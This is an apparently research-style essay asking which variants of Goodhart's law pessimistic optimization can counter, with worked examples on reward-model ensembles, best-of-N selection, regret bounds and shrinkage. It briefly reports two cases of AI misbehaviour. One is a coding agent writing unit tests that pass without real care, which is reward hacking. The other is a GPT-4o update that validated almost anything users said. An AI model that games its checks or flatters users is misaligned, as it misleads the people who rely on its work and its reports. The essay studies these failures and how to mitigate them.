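# Which Goodhart failures can pessimistic optimization address?

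## What are the four Goodhart variants, and what does a pessimistic optimizer do?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it for control. Most people know the shorter wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an open research glossary entry, credits that sentence to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models, credits it to a 1996 essay by K. Hoskin.

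An optimizer is anything that searches among options and picks one, such as a sports scout, a ministry or a computer program. The true goal is the quantity that the optimizer's designer wants to increase, and usually nobody can observe it directly. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the optimizer increases instead.

Pessimistic optimization is one proposed defence against Goodhart failures. A pessimistic optimizer works out a plausible lower bound on each option's value and picks the option with the highest bound, even if another option has a higher estimated value. How much this helps depends on why the proxy and the goal diverged.

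### Four ways for a proxy to fail

AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms in 2017. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave each one a small formal model. Below, G is the true goal and M is the proxy, which the paper calls the "metric". The running example is a basketball coach who wants skilled players (G) and chooses them by height (M).

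Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The model is M = G + noise, so an option with a very high M probably has both a high G and a favourable error. If G and the noise are independent and follow bell curves around zero with the same spread, an option with M = 4 has an expected G of only 2. This shortfall occurs even though the relation between M and G is intact. Similarly, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties is probably a weaker player than a coach would expect from his height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact proxy. It is also fairly mild, since options with a high M still have a higher G on average than the rest.

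Extremal Goodhart comes from leaving the region in which anyone observed the relation between proxy and goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to this failure:

- Someone fits too simple a model. The terms that it leaves out are small in the observed range, and selection moves to a place where they are large. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve goes wrong in this way.
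- The relation itself changes at some threshold a. Below it G = M + x, and above it G = M + y. Their example is a wind gauge that gives readings that are too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

Extra search can undo earlier gains in G. Suppose M and G are correlated across a cloud of points, but only points inside a circle of radius R around the origin are possible. If you draw a few points and keep the one with the highest M, it will tend to have a good G too. Drawing more points improves both for a while. With an enormous number of draws, though, the chosen point lies close to where M is highest on the circle, at M = R and G = 0. The boundary then determines which point is chosen, and the correlation hardly matters.

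Noise and extrapolation are both failures of selection, in which the optimizer keeps the states with M above a cut-off without changing how the world works. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose the coach stops recruiting tall players and buys thick-soled shoes for the existing ones. Their measured height goes up, but their skill does not. M and G correlate because both depend on some third factor X (here the players' build), or because G causes M, so setting M directly doesn't change G. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions further up the causal chain, on the shared cause or on a link between goal and proxy, which weaken the relation in less obvious ways. If a teacher drills pupils in general test-taking skills, scores on two different tests may both rise, but one score becomes a poorer guide to the other.

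A coach who only selects players avoids causal Goodhart, even with the wrong causal theory. Recruiting tall players works even if the coach is mistaken about why, and the mistake shows up as additional noise or bad extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant add that causal Goodhart requires no uncertainty and no false belief about the original relationship. A company may have an excellent model of wind speeds, build windmills based on it, and slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. This is a difficulty for pessimistic optimization, which works by penalizing uncertainty.

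*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on coding agents, illustrates the causal variant with unit tests (small automatic checks of each part of a program). The presence of tests correlates with correct code because careful programmers tend to write them, not because the tests make the code correct. A language model asked to add unit tests may write tests that pass, without the careful development that normally accompanies them.

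Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that has a different goal and knows what the proxy is. For example, players who learn that the coach picks by height can lie about their height. In the formal model, the optimizer's proxy is its goal plus a leftover term, M = G + X. The agent moves first and filters the available states for a high value of its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, this filter does nothing for the agent on average over all states. But the optimizer then keeps only the states with a high M, and those tend to have a large positive X. Where X is positive, the agent's filter favours states that serve the agent's goal, so the optimizer's selection ends up serving that goal too.

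Incentives can produce the same result without any prior hostility. In a story that may well be a legend, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. An agent can also use the other three mechanisms, for instance by steering the optimizer toward extreme states or by tampering with causes. Adversarial Goodhart differs from the other three in who causes the failure, and a table of M and G values may look much the same whoever causes it.

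### The pessimistic rule

An ordinary optimizer picks the option x with the highest estimate. A pessimistic one picks the x that maximizes

estimate(x) − κ · uncertainty(x)

where uncertainty(x) measures how far off the estimate might be and κ (kappa) is a number that the designer sets. The result of the subtraction is the option's lower confidence bound. With κ = 0 the rule reduces to choosing the highest estimate.

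Suppose a scout has to sign one of three players and estimates how many points per game each will score next season. The scout has watched the newcomer in four games, the second-year player for a full season and the veteran for ten seasons. The last three columns give the lower confidence bound for different values of κ.

| Player | Estimate | Uncertainty | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
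| Newcomer | 20 | 5 | **20** | 15 | 5 |
| Second-year player | 17 | 1.5 | 17 | **15.5** | 12.5 |
| Veteran | 15 | 0.5 | 15 | 14.5 | **13.5** |

The scout picks the newcomer when κ is below about 0.86, the second-year player when κ is between about 0.86 and 2, and the veteran when κ is above 2. If the scout were equally unsure about all three, the penalty would lower every score equally and the scout would pick the newcomer at any κ. So pessimism changes a choice only when some options are more uncertain than others.

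Pessimism can also reject good options. The newcomer may really be a 23-point player, in which case the cautious scout has passed over a star. Theorists can prove a limit on how much a pessimistic choice loses relative to the best available option, provided that the penalty is at least as large as the true estimation error.

A second way to be pessimistic needs no explicit error bars. The designer keeps several models of the situation, scores every option under each one, and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. The collection of models is called the uncertainty set, and the rule protects against the worst case among them.

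### Reward models, best-of-N and ensembles

Much of the experimental work on pessimism uses language models, where the proxy is usually a reward model, which developers train on human or other judgments to score an AI system's outputs. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, describes the standard training method. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between the numbers determines the predicted probability that people prefer one to the other: 50% for a difference of 0, about 73% for a difference of 1, and about 88% for a difference of 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible under these predictions. The finished model gives only one number per answer, which doesn't show whether the training data included many similar answers or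 none.

Optimizing such a number can go wrong in a commercial product. Lambert recounts how OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. One training signal, from a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had overpowered the main ones. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers reported that it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery.

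The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N, which generates N candidate answers and keeps the one that scores highest. This is selection in the sense above, because it changes only which answer is chosen, not the language model. Raising N increases the optimization pressure. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured this pressure as log N − (N − 1)/N, the distance between the distribution of chosen answers and the distribution of ordinary ones. Because of the logarithm, pressure grows slowly with N, and their largest run, with 12,500 candidates per prompt, reached only 8.4 on that scale.

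Sampling more candidate answers improves the selected answer at first, then often makes it worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a three-billion-parameter Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used a reward model to pick one of up to 512 answers. The share of correct picks peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of atypical answers in the pool. The reward model is reasonably accurate on typical answers but gives some atypical ones high scores for reasons unrelated to correctness.

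Their remedy is the lower-confidence-bound rule, which subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from the reward model's score for each candidate and keeps the candidate with the highest result. The hard part is getting the uncertainty estimate. According to *RewardUQ*, the most common source is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task. The designer trusts a score less when the members disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five members on identical data and varied only the random seed, which changes the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

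An optimizer still has to combine the five scores into one. Coste and colleagues point out that averaging them is not conservative, since one member that greatly overrates an answer can pull the average up. They tested two pessimistic alternatives. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, so an answer can only look too good if every member overrates it. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a weight like κ above; λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-N experiments. Because the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the penalty grows faster than the disagreement.

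The three rules can pick three different winners, as with these made-up scores:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 2 | **8.4** | 2 | 3.28 |
| B | 9, 9, 8, 8, 5 | 7.8 | 5 | **6.72** |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 6.6 | **6** | 6.48 |

Four of the five members give Answer A a very high score, and one does not. Either the dissenting member has detected a real defect or its score is wrong, and we can't tell which from the five scores alone.

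Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are cases of one formula. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model against a reward model.) Imagine an opponent who may shift probability toward the lower scores but pays a price β for each unit of shift. This opponent is a mathematical device and has nothing to do with the agents in adversarial Goodhart. The worst it can do leaves an answer with the value

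−β · log(average of e^(−score/β))

When β is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent from shifting probability, and the value is the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the value is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so a variance penalty with weight λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1.

Averaging assumes that the uncertainty is irrelevant, taking the minimum assumes that the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, and the variance penalty assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped. When they are not, the penalty can be too large. With λ = 1, answer A would get 8.4 − 10.24 = −1.84, well below any member's score, and Hahami and colleagues note that no weighting of the members could produce such a value.

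### The claim

Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* considers a related remedy, which is to spread probability over many candidate goals and maximize the expected value. Demski concluded that this helps with regressional Goodhart if the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that experience has corrected any systematic tendency to be too high or too low. Calibration does little for extremal Goodhart, because an optimizer has rarely had the chance to correct its estimates at extreme values. Demski thought adversarial Goodhart seemed to call for randomized choices, and the essay leaves causal Goodhart aside. Demski also worried that maximizing expected value can sacrifice the true goal entirely if doing so scores well on enough of the wrong candidates.

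Unlike an average, a lower bound gives a low score to any option that is terrible under one candidate goal, however good it is under the others. It should also penalize options most in unfamiliar territory, where the estimates have the least support. This suggests that pessimistic optimization helps more with extremal Goodhart than Demski thinks. There is less reason to expect it to help with causal and adversarial Goodhart, since a causal mistake can be part of an estimate that all the data support, and an agent who knows the rule can search for options that combine a high score with low apparent uncertainty. The claim to test is therefore that pessimistic optimization protects against regressional and extremal Goodhart but does little against the causal and adversarial variants.

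## What has to be true for a lower bound to protect the optimizer?

The case for pessimistic optimization rests on a short proof that limits regret, which is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the one chosen. The same proof applies whether the options are basketball players or chatbot answers. It relies on several assumptions, and the four Goodhart variants can break different ones.

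### From an error bound to a regret bound

As before, G(x) is the true goal value of option x and M(x) is the estimate. Let Γ(x) (gamma) stand for the whole penalty that the pessimist subtracts, which for the basketball scout was κ times the uncertainty. Suppose that the estimate is never off by more than the penalty:

|M(x) − G(x)| ≤ Γ(x) for every option x

A penalty with this property is a valid error bound. A statistician can usually guarantee this property only with high probability, say 95%, and the conclusion then holds with the same probability.

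Call the best option b and the pessimist's pick p.

1. G(p) ≥ M(p) − Γ(p), because the estimate exceeds the truth by at most the penalty.
2. M(p) − Γ(p) ≥ M(b) − Γ(b), because the pessimist picked the option with the highest lower bound.
3. M(b) − Γ(b) ≥ G(b) − 2Γ(b), because the estimate of b falls short of the truth by at most Γ(b).

So G(p) ≥ G(b) − 2Γ(b), and the pessimist's regret is at most 2Γ(b).

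A greedy optimizer picks the option g with the highest estimate. Then G(g) ≥ M(g) − Γ(g) ≥ M(b) − Γ(g) ≥ G(b) − Γ(b) − Γ(g), so its regret is at most Γ(b) + Γ(g). Here is a case with made-up numbers:

| Option | True value | Estimate | Γ | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Overrated | 4.6 | 9.6 | 5 | 4.6 |

The greedy optimizer picks the overrated option and loses 5.4, just under its limit of 5.5. The pessimist can lose at most 1, and here it picks the best option and loses nothing. If a third option had a lower bound above 9, the pessimist would pick it instead, but its true value would also have to be above 9.

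The pessimist's limit depends heavily on how uncertain the best option is, but not on how uncertain the others are. If we swap the penalties, so that Γ is 5 at the best option and 0.5 at the greedy pick, the greedy limit is still 5.5 but the pessimist's rises to 10. A well-measured runner-up can lower that limit, because the same proof works with any option c in place of the best option b and gives a regret of at most G(b) − G(c) + 2Γ(c). If c is only 0.3 worse than b and Γ(c) is 0.5, the pessimist's regret is at most 1.3.

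*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a more general version that holds for any proxy. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option is not badly underestimated. Overestimates have to be small everywhere, because a single large one can lead the optimizer to choose a bad option. Pessimism reduces overestimation but increases underestimation. If the designer applies only a fraction α of the penalty, the regret limit is (1 + α) times Γ at a good option plus (1 − α) times the largest Γ anywhere. If those two values of Γ are 0.5 and 5, the limit is 5.5 for α = 0, 3.25 for α = 0.5 and 1 for α = 1.

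### What pessimism removes, and what it leaves

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the argument to sequences of decisions. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) from existing records, such as hospital files, and can't try anything new. Jin and colleagues split the learned policy's shortfall into three parts. For a single greedy choice the split is

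[M(g) − G(g)] + [G(b) − M(b)] + [M(b) − M(g)]

and everything cancels except the regret, G(b) − G(g). The opening bracket, which they call "spurious correlation", is the overestimate at the chosen option. The middle one, "intrinsic uncertainty", is the underestimate at the best option. The last one is "optimization error", which is never positive if the optimizer really does pick the highest estimate. In the table above, the three parts are 5, 0.5 and −0.1.

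Pessimism removes the spurious correlation because a valid lower bound never exceeds an option's true value, so the chosen option can't be overrated. But the underestimate at the best option can grow from Γ(b) to 2Γ(b). Jin and colleagues show that no method can eliminate the uncertainty about the best option, because the data don't contain the missing information. Over a sequence of decisions, the penalties along the best path add up, so with ten steps and a Γ of 0.5 at each, the limit on the total underestimate is 10.

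Jin and colleagues use "spurious correlation" to mean a correlation between the errors in the estimates and the optimizer's choice, though the term more often describes two things that go together without either causing the other. If the estimates were unbiased and the optimizer chose at random, the error in the chosen action's estimate would average out to zero. But the optimizer picks the action with the highest estimate, and an action that someone tried only once can have the highest estimate because of one lucky result.

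*Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary society in which good deeds improve a person's chances of ending up well off. Some people behave badly and do well anyway, so a robot that learns from a small sample of lives may favour bad deeds. A larger sample would correct the robot, but it wouldn't help the coach who buys thick-soled shoes, because records of many more tall players would show the same correlation between height and skill.

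Buckman and colleagues call the effect by an older name, the optimizer's curse, which Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) lists as a case of regressional Goodhart. So the theorem of Jin and colleagues is good evidence about noise and thin data, but no evidence about causal Goodhart.

There is also some dispute about how strongly the theory favours pessimism. Jin and colleagues prove that their pessimistic method is close to minimax optimal in the class of problems they study, meaning that no other method has a much better worst case. But in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that for a single choice among k options, the greedy rule and even an optimistic rule, which picks the option with the highest upper bound, are also minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The optimistic rule does better when the records cover only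 the bad options, because it picks an untried good option while the pessimistic rule picks a bad one.

Their argument for pessimism is that such cases are rare. Suppose there are ten options, and the records cover a random five thoroughly and the other five with one trial each. Their result implies that the pessimist has a lower regret limit than the optimist for at least 251 of the 252 possible sets of five. With two options and one of them well covered, the result guarantees this for only one of the two possible choices. Real records aren't random, and Buckman and colleagues point out that a designer can often include expert demonstrations, which makes it more likely that a good option is well measured.

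### Four assumptions in the proof

| What has to be true | Where the proof uses it | Variant that mainly threatens it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The penalty is at least as large as the error | Steps 1 and 3 | Regressional |
| That holds for every option within reach | Step 1, since nobody knows in advance which option will win | Extremal |
| The estimate concerns the effect of choosing the option on the goal | The meaning of G(x) | Causal |
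| The options' values don't change in response to the rule | G(x) stays the same throughout | Adversarial |

The conditions in the lower two rows are easy to overlook because the inequality |M(x) − G(x)| ≤ Γ(x) depends on them but doesn't state them. Jin and colleagues require the dataset to be "compliant", which means that the records come from the same environment in which the policy will act, and that each outcome depends on the past only through the recorded situation and action. The data collector may have chosen the actions in any way, even adversarially, but compliance fails if those choices depended on an unrecorded factor that also affected the outcomes (a confounder). It also fails if the environment changes later.

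### Does the penalty cover the error?

For repeated independent trials of an option, a statistical formula gives a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the number of trials and grows with the noise. There is no such formula for a reward model, and subtracting an uncertainty estimate doesn't by itself make the result a lower bound. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) defines a pessimism penalty but notes that reading it as a valid lower-confidence correction would take a separate calibration result. Deng and colleagues blame poor uncertainty estimates for earlier failures of pessimism in practice. Their method keeps the learner close to the recorded behaviour early in training, while the uncertainty estimates are still unreliable, and then gradually loosens that restriction.

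Each of the three ways of combining an ensemble's scores requires a different condition on the error. Taking the mean amounts to setting Γ to zero, so it gives a valid bound only where the average score is no higher than the truth. The lowest score is a valid bound unless every member overrates the answer. This is a weaker condition, but Hahami and colleagues cite experiments in which the lowest score did worse than the mean because the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

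When the scores aren't bell-shaped, the variance penalty can be too small as well as too large. Answer A had four scores of 10 and one of 2. With β = 5, which makes the imaginary opponent fairly weak, the exact formula gives 7.09 and the variance rule gives 7.38, so the variance penalty is too small.

Even the exact formula doesn't produce a confidence bound in the statistical sense, because the chance that the true reward lies below the penalized score changes with the ensemble's spread. Suppose the ensemble's scores are bell-shaped and perfectly calibrated, and β = 1, so that the penalty is half the variance. With a standard deviation of 4, the penalty is 8, and the true reward lies below the penalized score about 2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty is 0.02, and this happens 46% of the time. The harm is limited because a penalty that falls short by some amount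 adds at most that amount to the regret limit, and a well-calibrated ensemble with a small spread rarely has a large error. A small spread is dangerous when the ensemble's members are all badly wrong.

The variance estimated from a small ensemble is also unreliable. Hahami and colleagues put its typical error at 71% for five members, and by the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members. They also trace some of the miscalibration to the training labels, which record only which answer won and so don't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% preference. They suggest keeping the annotators' confidence and training on that instead.

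A valid penalty can still be useless, because if Γ is enormous everywhere, every lower bound is correct but too loose to help. Yu and colleagues therefore require that the penalized score in best-of-N selection not exceed the true reward, and that it be close to the true reward for good answers. In a simplified model with linear rewards, they prove that their rule's advantage over ordinary best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(log N). In this model, the rule's loss relative to the best candidate also becomes a negligible share of that candidate's value as N grows. The proof requires strong conditions on the reward model and on the network that estimates uncertainty.

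### Does it cover every option within reach?

Suppose a designer computes a separate 95% interval for each of 1,000 options. About 50 of the intervals will miss the true value, roughly half of them by being too high, and a search for the highest lower bound tends to find those. The usual remedy is to widen all the intervals until they are likely to all contain their true values at once. In the bound that Xiao and colleagues use, the penalty for an option with n trials is √(2 log(k/δ)) / √n, where k is the number of options and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For δ = 5%, the numerator is 2.4 for one option, 4.5 for a thousand and 5.8 for a million. The penalty therefore grows slowly with the number of options, provided that each one has been tried. Options far from the data have no trials, so their penalty is only as good as the model that extrapolates it.

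Another approach is to limit what the optimizer can reach. In RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the language model as it was before this stage of training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that with such a penalty, greedy optimization achieves guarantees of the same order as those earlier work obtained with pessimism. This works because, for true rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy gives every answer a probability within a factor of e^η of the reference model's, so an answer that the reference model almost never gives cannot become common. The weaker the penalty, the larger η is.

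This is a serious objection to the view that pessimism is necessary, but it weakens as η grows. The online guarantee of Wu and colleagues contains the factor e^η, which is 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), the known fast guarantees for learning from fixed data without pessimism require either data that cover every policy or an amount of data that may grow exponentially with η. With pessimism, the amount grows only polynomially, and the data need to cover only the best policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of the best policy as necessary and sufficient in this setting. So pessimism adds little when optimization is mild and much more when it is strong, which is when Goodhart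 effects are worst.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that shows how much it takes to cover every option when the data are human preferences. The paper modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The modified method, PEPO, divides the preference data into L separate parts and trains one model on each. It favours answers to which all the models assign high probability, by weighting each answer by the lowest adjusted probability that any model gives it.

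The theorem limits how much worse PEPO can do than any comparison policy, and the limit depends on how well the data cover that policy. The coefficient that measures coverage is 10 if the comparison policy always gives an answer that makes up 10% of the data, and 1,000 if that answer makes up 0.1%. The amount of data required grows in proportion to this coefficient. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding coefficient is the largest one over all policies, including those that give answers the data hardly contain.

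The proof relies on a lemma that the lower bound holds for all prompts and all answers at once. The lemma requires L to be at least 3.5 · log(prompts × answers² / δ). With 100 possible prompts, 50 possible answers and δ = 5%, that means 54 models, but Barla and colleagues got good results in their experiments with two or three. Plain DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few rounds of training and then fell, while PEPO's rose and stayed up. At its best, PEPO reached 76.1% with a Llama model, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimization. A larger L made results worse for two of the models tested, because each part of the data became smaller.

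These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them, because the experiments used far fewer models than it requires. The theorem also assumes finite lists of prompts and answers, and its limit on the loss grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which is extremely large for a language model. This gap between theory and experiment is typical of the field. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings.

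### Is it the right quantity, and does it stay put?

In the proof, G(x) is the value of the goal if the optimizer chooses x. Records usually show the average value of the goal in cases where x occurred. The two agree if the optimizer only selects among things that already exist. Garrabrant gives the example of choosing an algorithm by its test results, where the choice doesn't change how well the algorithm works.

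A lower bound can be correct on average for a given measurement but too high when the optimizer intervenes to produce that measurement. Suppose players who measure 2.05 metres score 15 points per game on average, and a coach has enough records to know this to within 0.1 points. A 2.00-metre player in five-centimetre soles also measures 2.05 metres, but scores 12 points per game. The lower bound of 14.9 is correct for the average player of that measured height, but 2.9 points too high for this player. More records would shrink the 0.1-point penalty without reducing the error.

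Preference data raise the same problem. In Barla and colleagues' theorem, the true reward is whatever quantity explains which answers people marked as better. If people mark flattering answers as better, a policy that flatters them can have a high true reward in this sense, and the theorem still holds whether or not the answers are good for them.

The proof also treats the options' values as fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that existing frameworks ignore how deploying a policy can change the rewards or how the environment responds to actions. Other agents can cause such changes. If the bound holds for every option, including those other agents propose, an agent who only adds options to the list can't push the pessimist's regret above 2Γ(b). An agent can still do harm by keeping good options off the list, finding options where the penalty is too small, or changing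 an option's value after the optimizer has estimated it.

The scout's veteran could do the last of these. With κ = 3, his lower bound is 13.5, one point above the second-year player's. If he knows the rule, he can skip summer training and still get the contract. The scout's uncertainty about him is low because of ten seasons of statistics, but those statistics come from seasons when he trained.

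## When does pessimism correct for selecting on noise?

Pessimism changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, as the scout example illustrated. In that case it often improves the choice, but averaging over the uncertainty does better if the optimizer knows how the true values are distributed.

### Equal noise

Take the model M = G + noise again. Suppose that the true values follow a bell curve with mean m and variance v, and that the noise follows an independent bell curve with mean zero and variance s². The best prediction of G from M is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the noise is independent of G, the covariance is v and the variance of M is v + s². So

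expected G given M = m + (M − m) · v / (v + s²)

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the options. Suppose basketball players have an average skill of 5 with a variance of 4, and a skill test adds noise with a variance of 1. The fraction is then 0.8, so a player who scores 8 has an expected skill of 7.4, and one who scores 11 has an expected skill of 9.8.

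*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it holds approximately for noise of any other shape within a very narrow range. It also points out that, under the formula, the expected true value always rises with the proxy. So if harder optimization makes the true value fall, this simple kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

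When all the scores are equally noisy, the option with the highest score also has the highest expected true value. This is why *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises taking the highest proxy value when regressional Goodhart is the only problem. The greedy, pessimistic and optimistic rules that Xiao and colleagues compare all pick that option when every option has the same number of trials. In this case, a designer can improve the choice only by improving the proxy.

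A constant penalty lowers an inflated forecast, but usually by the wrong amount. In the example, the right correction is to subtract 0.6 from a score of 8 and 1.2 from a score of 11. A score of 2 should be raised by 0.6, because a player with a very low score probably had bad luck. A penalty of 1 instead subtracts 1 from all three scores. Garrabrant suggests choosing with one proxy and forecasting with a second whose error is independent of the first proxy's error. Machine learning developers do this when they set aside some data for testing.

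Selecting on a proxy can still work when the proxy tracks skill less closely among the top scorers. In the example, the correlation between score and skill is 0.89 among all players but only about 0.53 among the top 1% of scorers. Those top scorers still average 9.8 in skill, compared with 5 for all players. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern "benign".

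They also drop the assumption that the noise is independent of the goal. If the two have covariance c, the slope becomes (v + c) / (v + s² + 2c). The slope is always positive when the noise varies less than the goal does. But with v = 4, s² = 16 and c = −6, the slope is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. Picking the highest score is then worse than picking at random, and subtracting the same penalty from every option doesn't help.

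### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the same problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of alternatives for companies and governments. Suppose that three investments are all really worth 0, and that an analyst's estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. Selecting the highest estimate favors errors that are too high, so the selected estimate is 0.85 on average, and a company that trusts it will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 investments, the average disappointment is about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

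Disappointment isn't the same as regret. In this example the company has no regret at all, because the other investments are no better. Smith and Winkler also simulated three alternatives whose true values differ by a fixed gap:

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

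The disappointment figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. An error in their original simulation gave 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the corrected value.

Their remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, updates it with the estimates, and ranks the alternatives by their updated averages, or posterior means. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each estimate toward the prior mean. If the true values and the estimation errors both follow bell curves, the variance-share formula gives the posterior mean.

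Readers of Muehlhauser's essay objected that it is often unclear which prior to use. One answer is hierarchical modelling, which estimates the prior from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did other researchers in a paper a year later.

An example from the comments on Muehlhauser's essay shows how the rules compare. There are ten boxes of gold coins, and the first is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each label's error is the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Each of these nine boxes actually holds 45 coins.

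A greedy optimizer takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins. The dice noise has a standard deviation of about 8, so a pessimist switches to the exact box only if κ is above about 1.2. With κ = 1, the pessimist also mistakenly takes the box marked 60, because the penalty doesn't account for 60 being the highest of nine noisy labels.

Shrinkage can work from the labels alone. The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves 5 for real differences between the boxes, a share of 5 / 71.5 = 0.07. The estimate for the box marked 60 is therefore 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4 = 49.4, slightly below the value of the exact box.

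### Unequal noise

Using the earlier prior, with mean 5 and variance 4, we can compare two pairs of options. In the first pair, A scores 8 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and B scores 10 with a standard deviation of 4. In the second pair, C scores 4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and D scores 6 with a standard deviation of 3.

| Option | Score | Noise s.d. | Expected true value | Lower bound at κ = 1 | κ at which the two would agree |
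| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 1 | **7.4** | **7** | 0.6 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6.0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| C | 4 | 0.1 | 4.0 | **3.9** | −0.02 |
| D | 6 | 3 | **5.3** | 3 | 0.23 |

A greedy optimizer picks B over A. This is a mistake on average, because only a fifth of B's lead over the average is likely to be real. Shrinkage corrects the mistake, and so does pessimism for any κ above 0.67.

In the second pair, the greedy optimizer and the shrinkage rule both pick D, which has about a 78% chance of being the better option. The pessimist picks C, so pessimism makes the choice worse here.

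The two corrections differ because the penalty depends only on how noisy a score is, while shrinkage also depends on how far the score is from the average. C and D both score close to the average, so there is little good luck to remove. The last column shows that no single κ would reproduce the expected values of all four options. The difference is greatest for untested options, which a pessimist treats as terrible and the shrinkage rule treats as typical. As the noise in a score grows without limit, the expected true value approaches the average of 5, but the lower bound keeps falling without limit.

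Applying shrinkage first and the penalty afterwards doesn't solve this. After shrinkage, D has an expected value of 5.3 and a remaining standard deviation of 1.66, so its lower bound at κ = 1 is 3.64, below C's, which is still 3.90. Shrinkage has already corrected properly for noise, so the penalty is an extra deduction.

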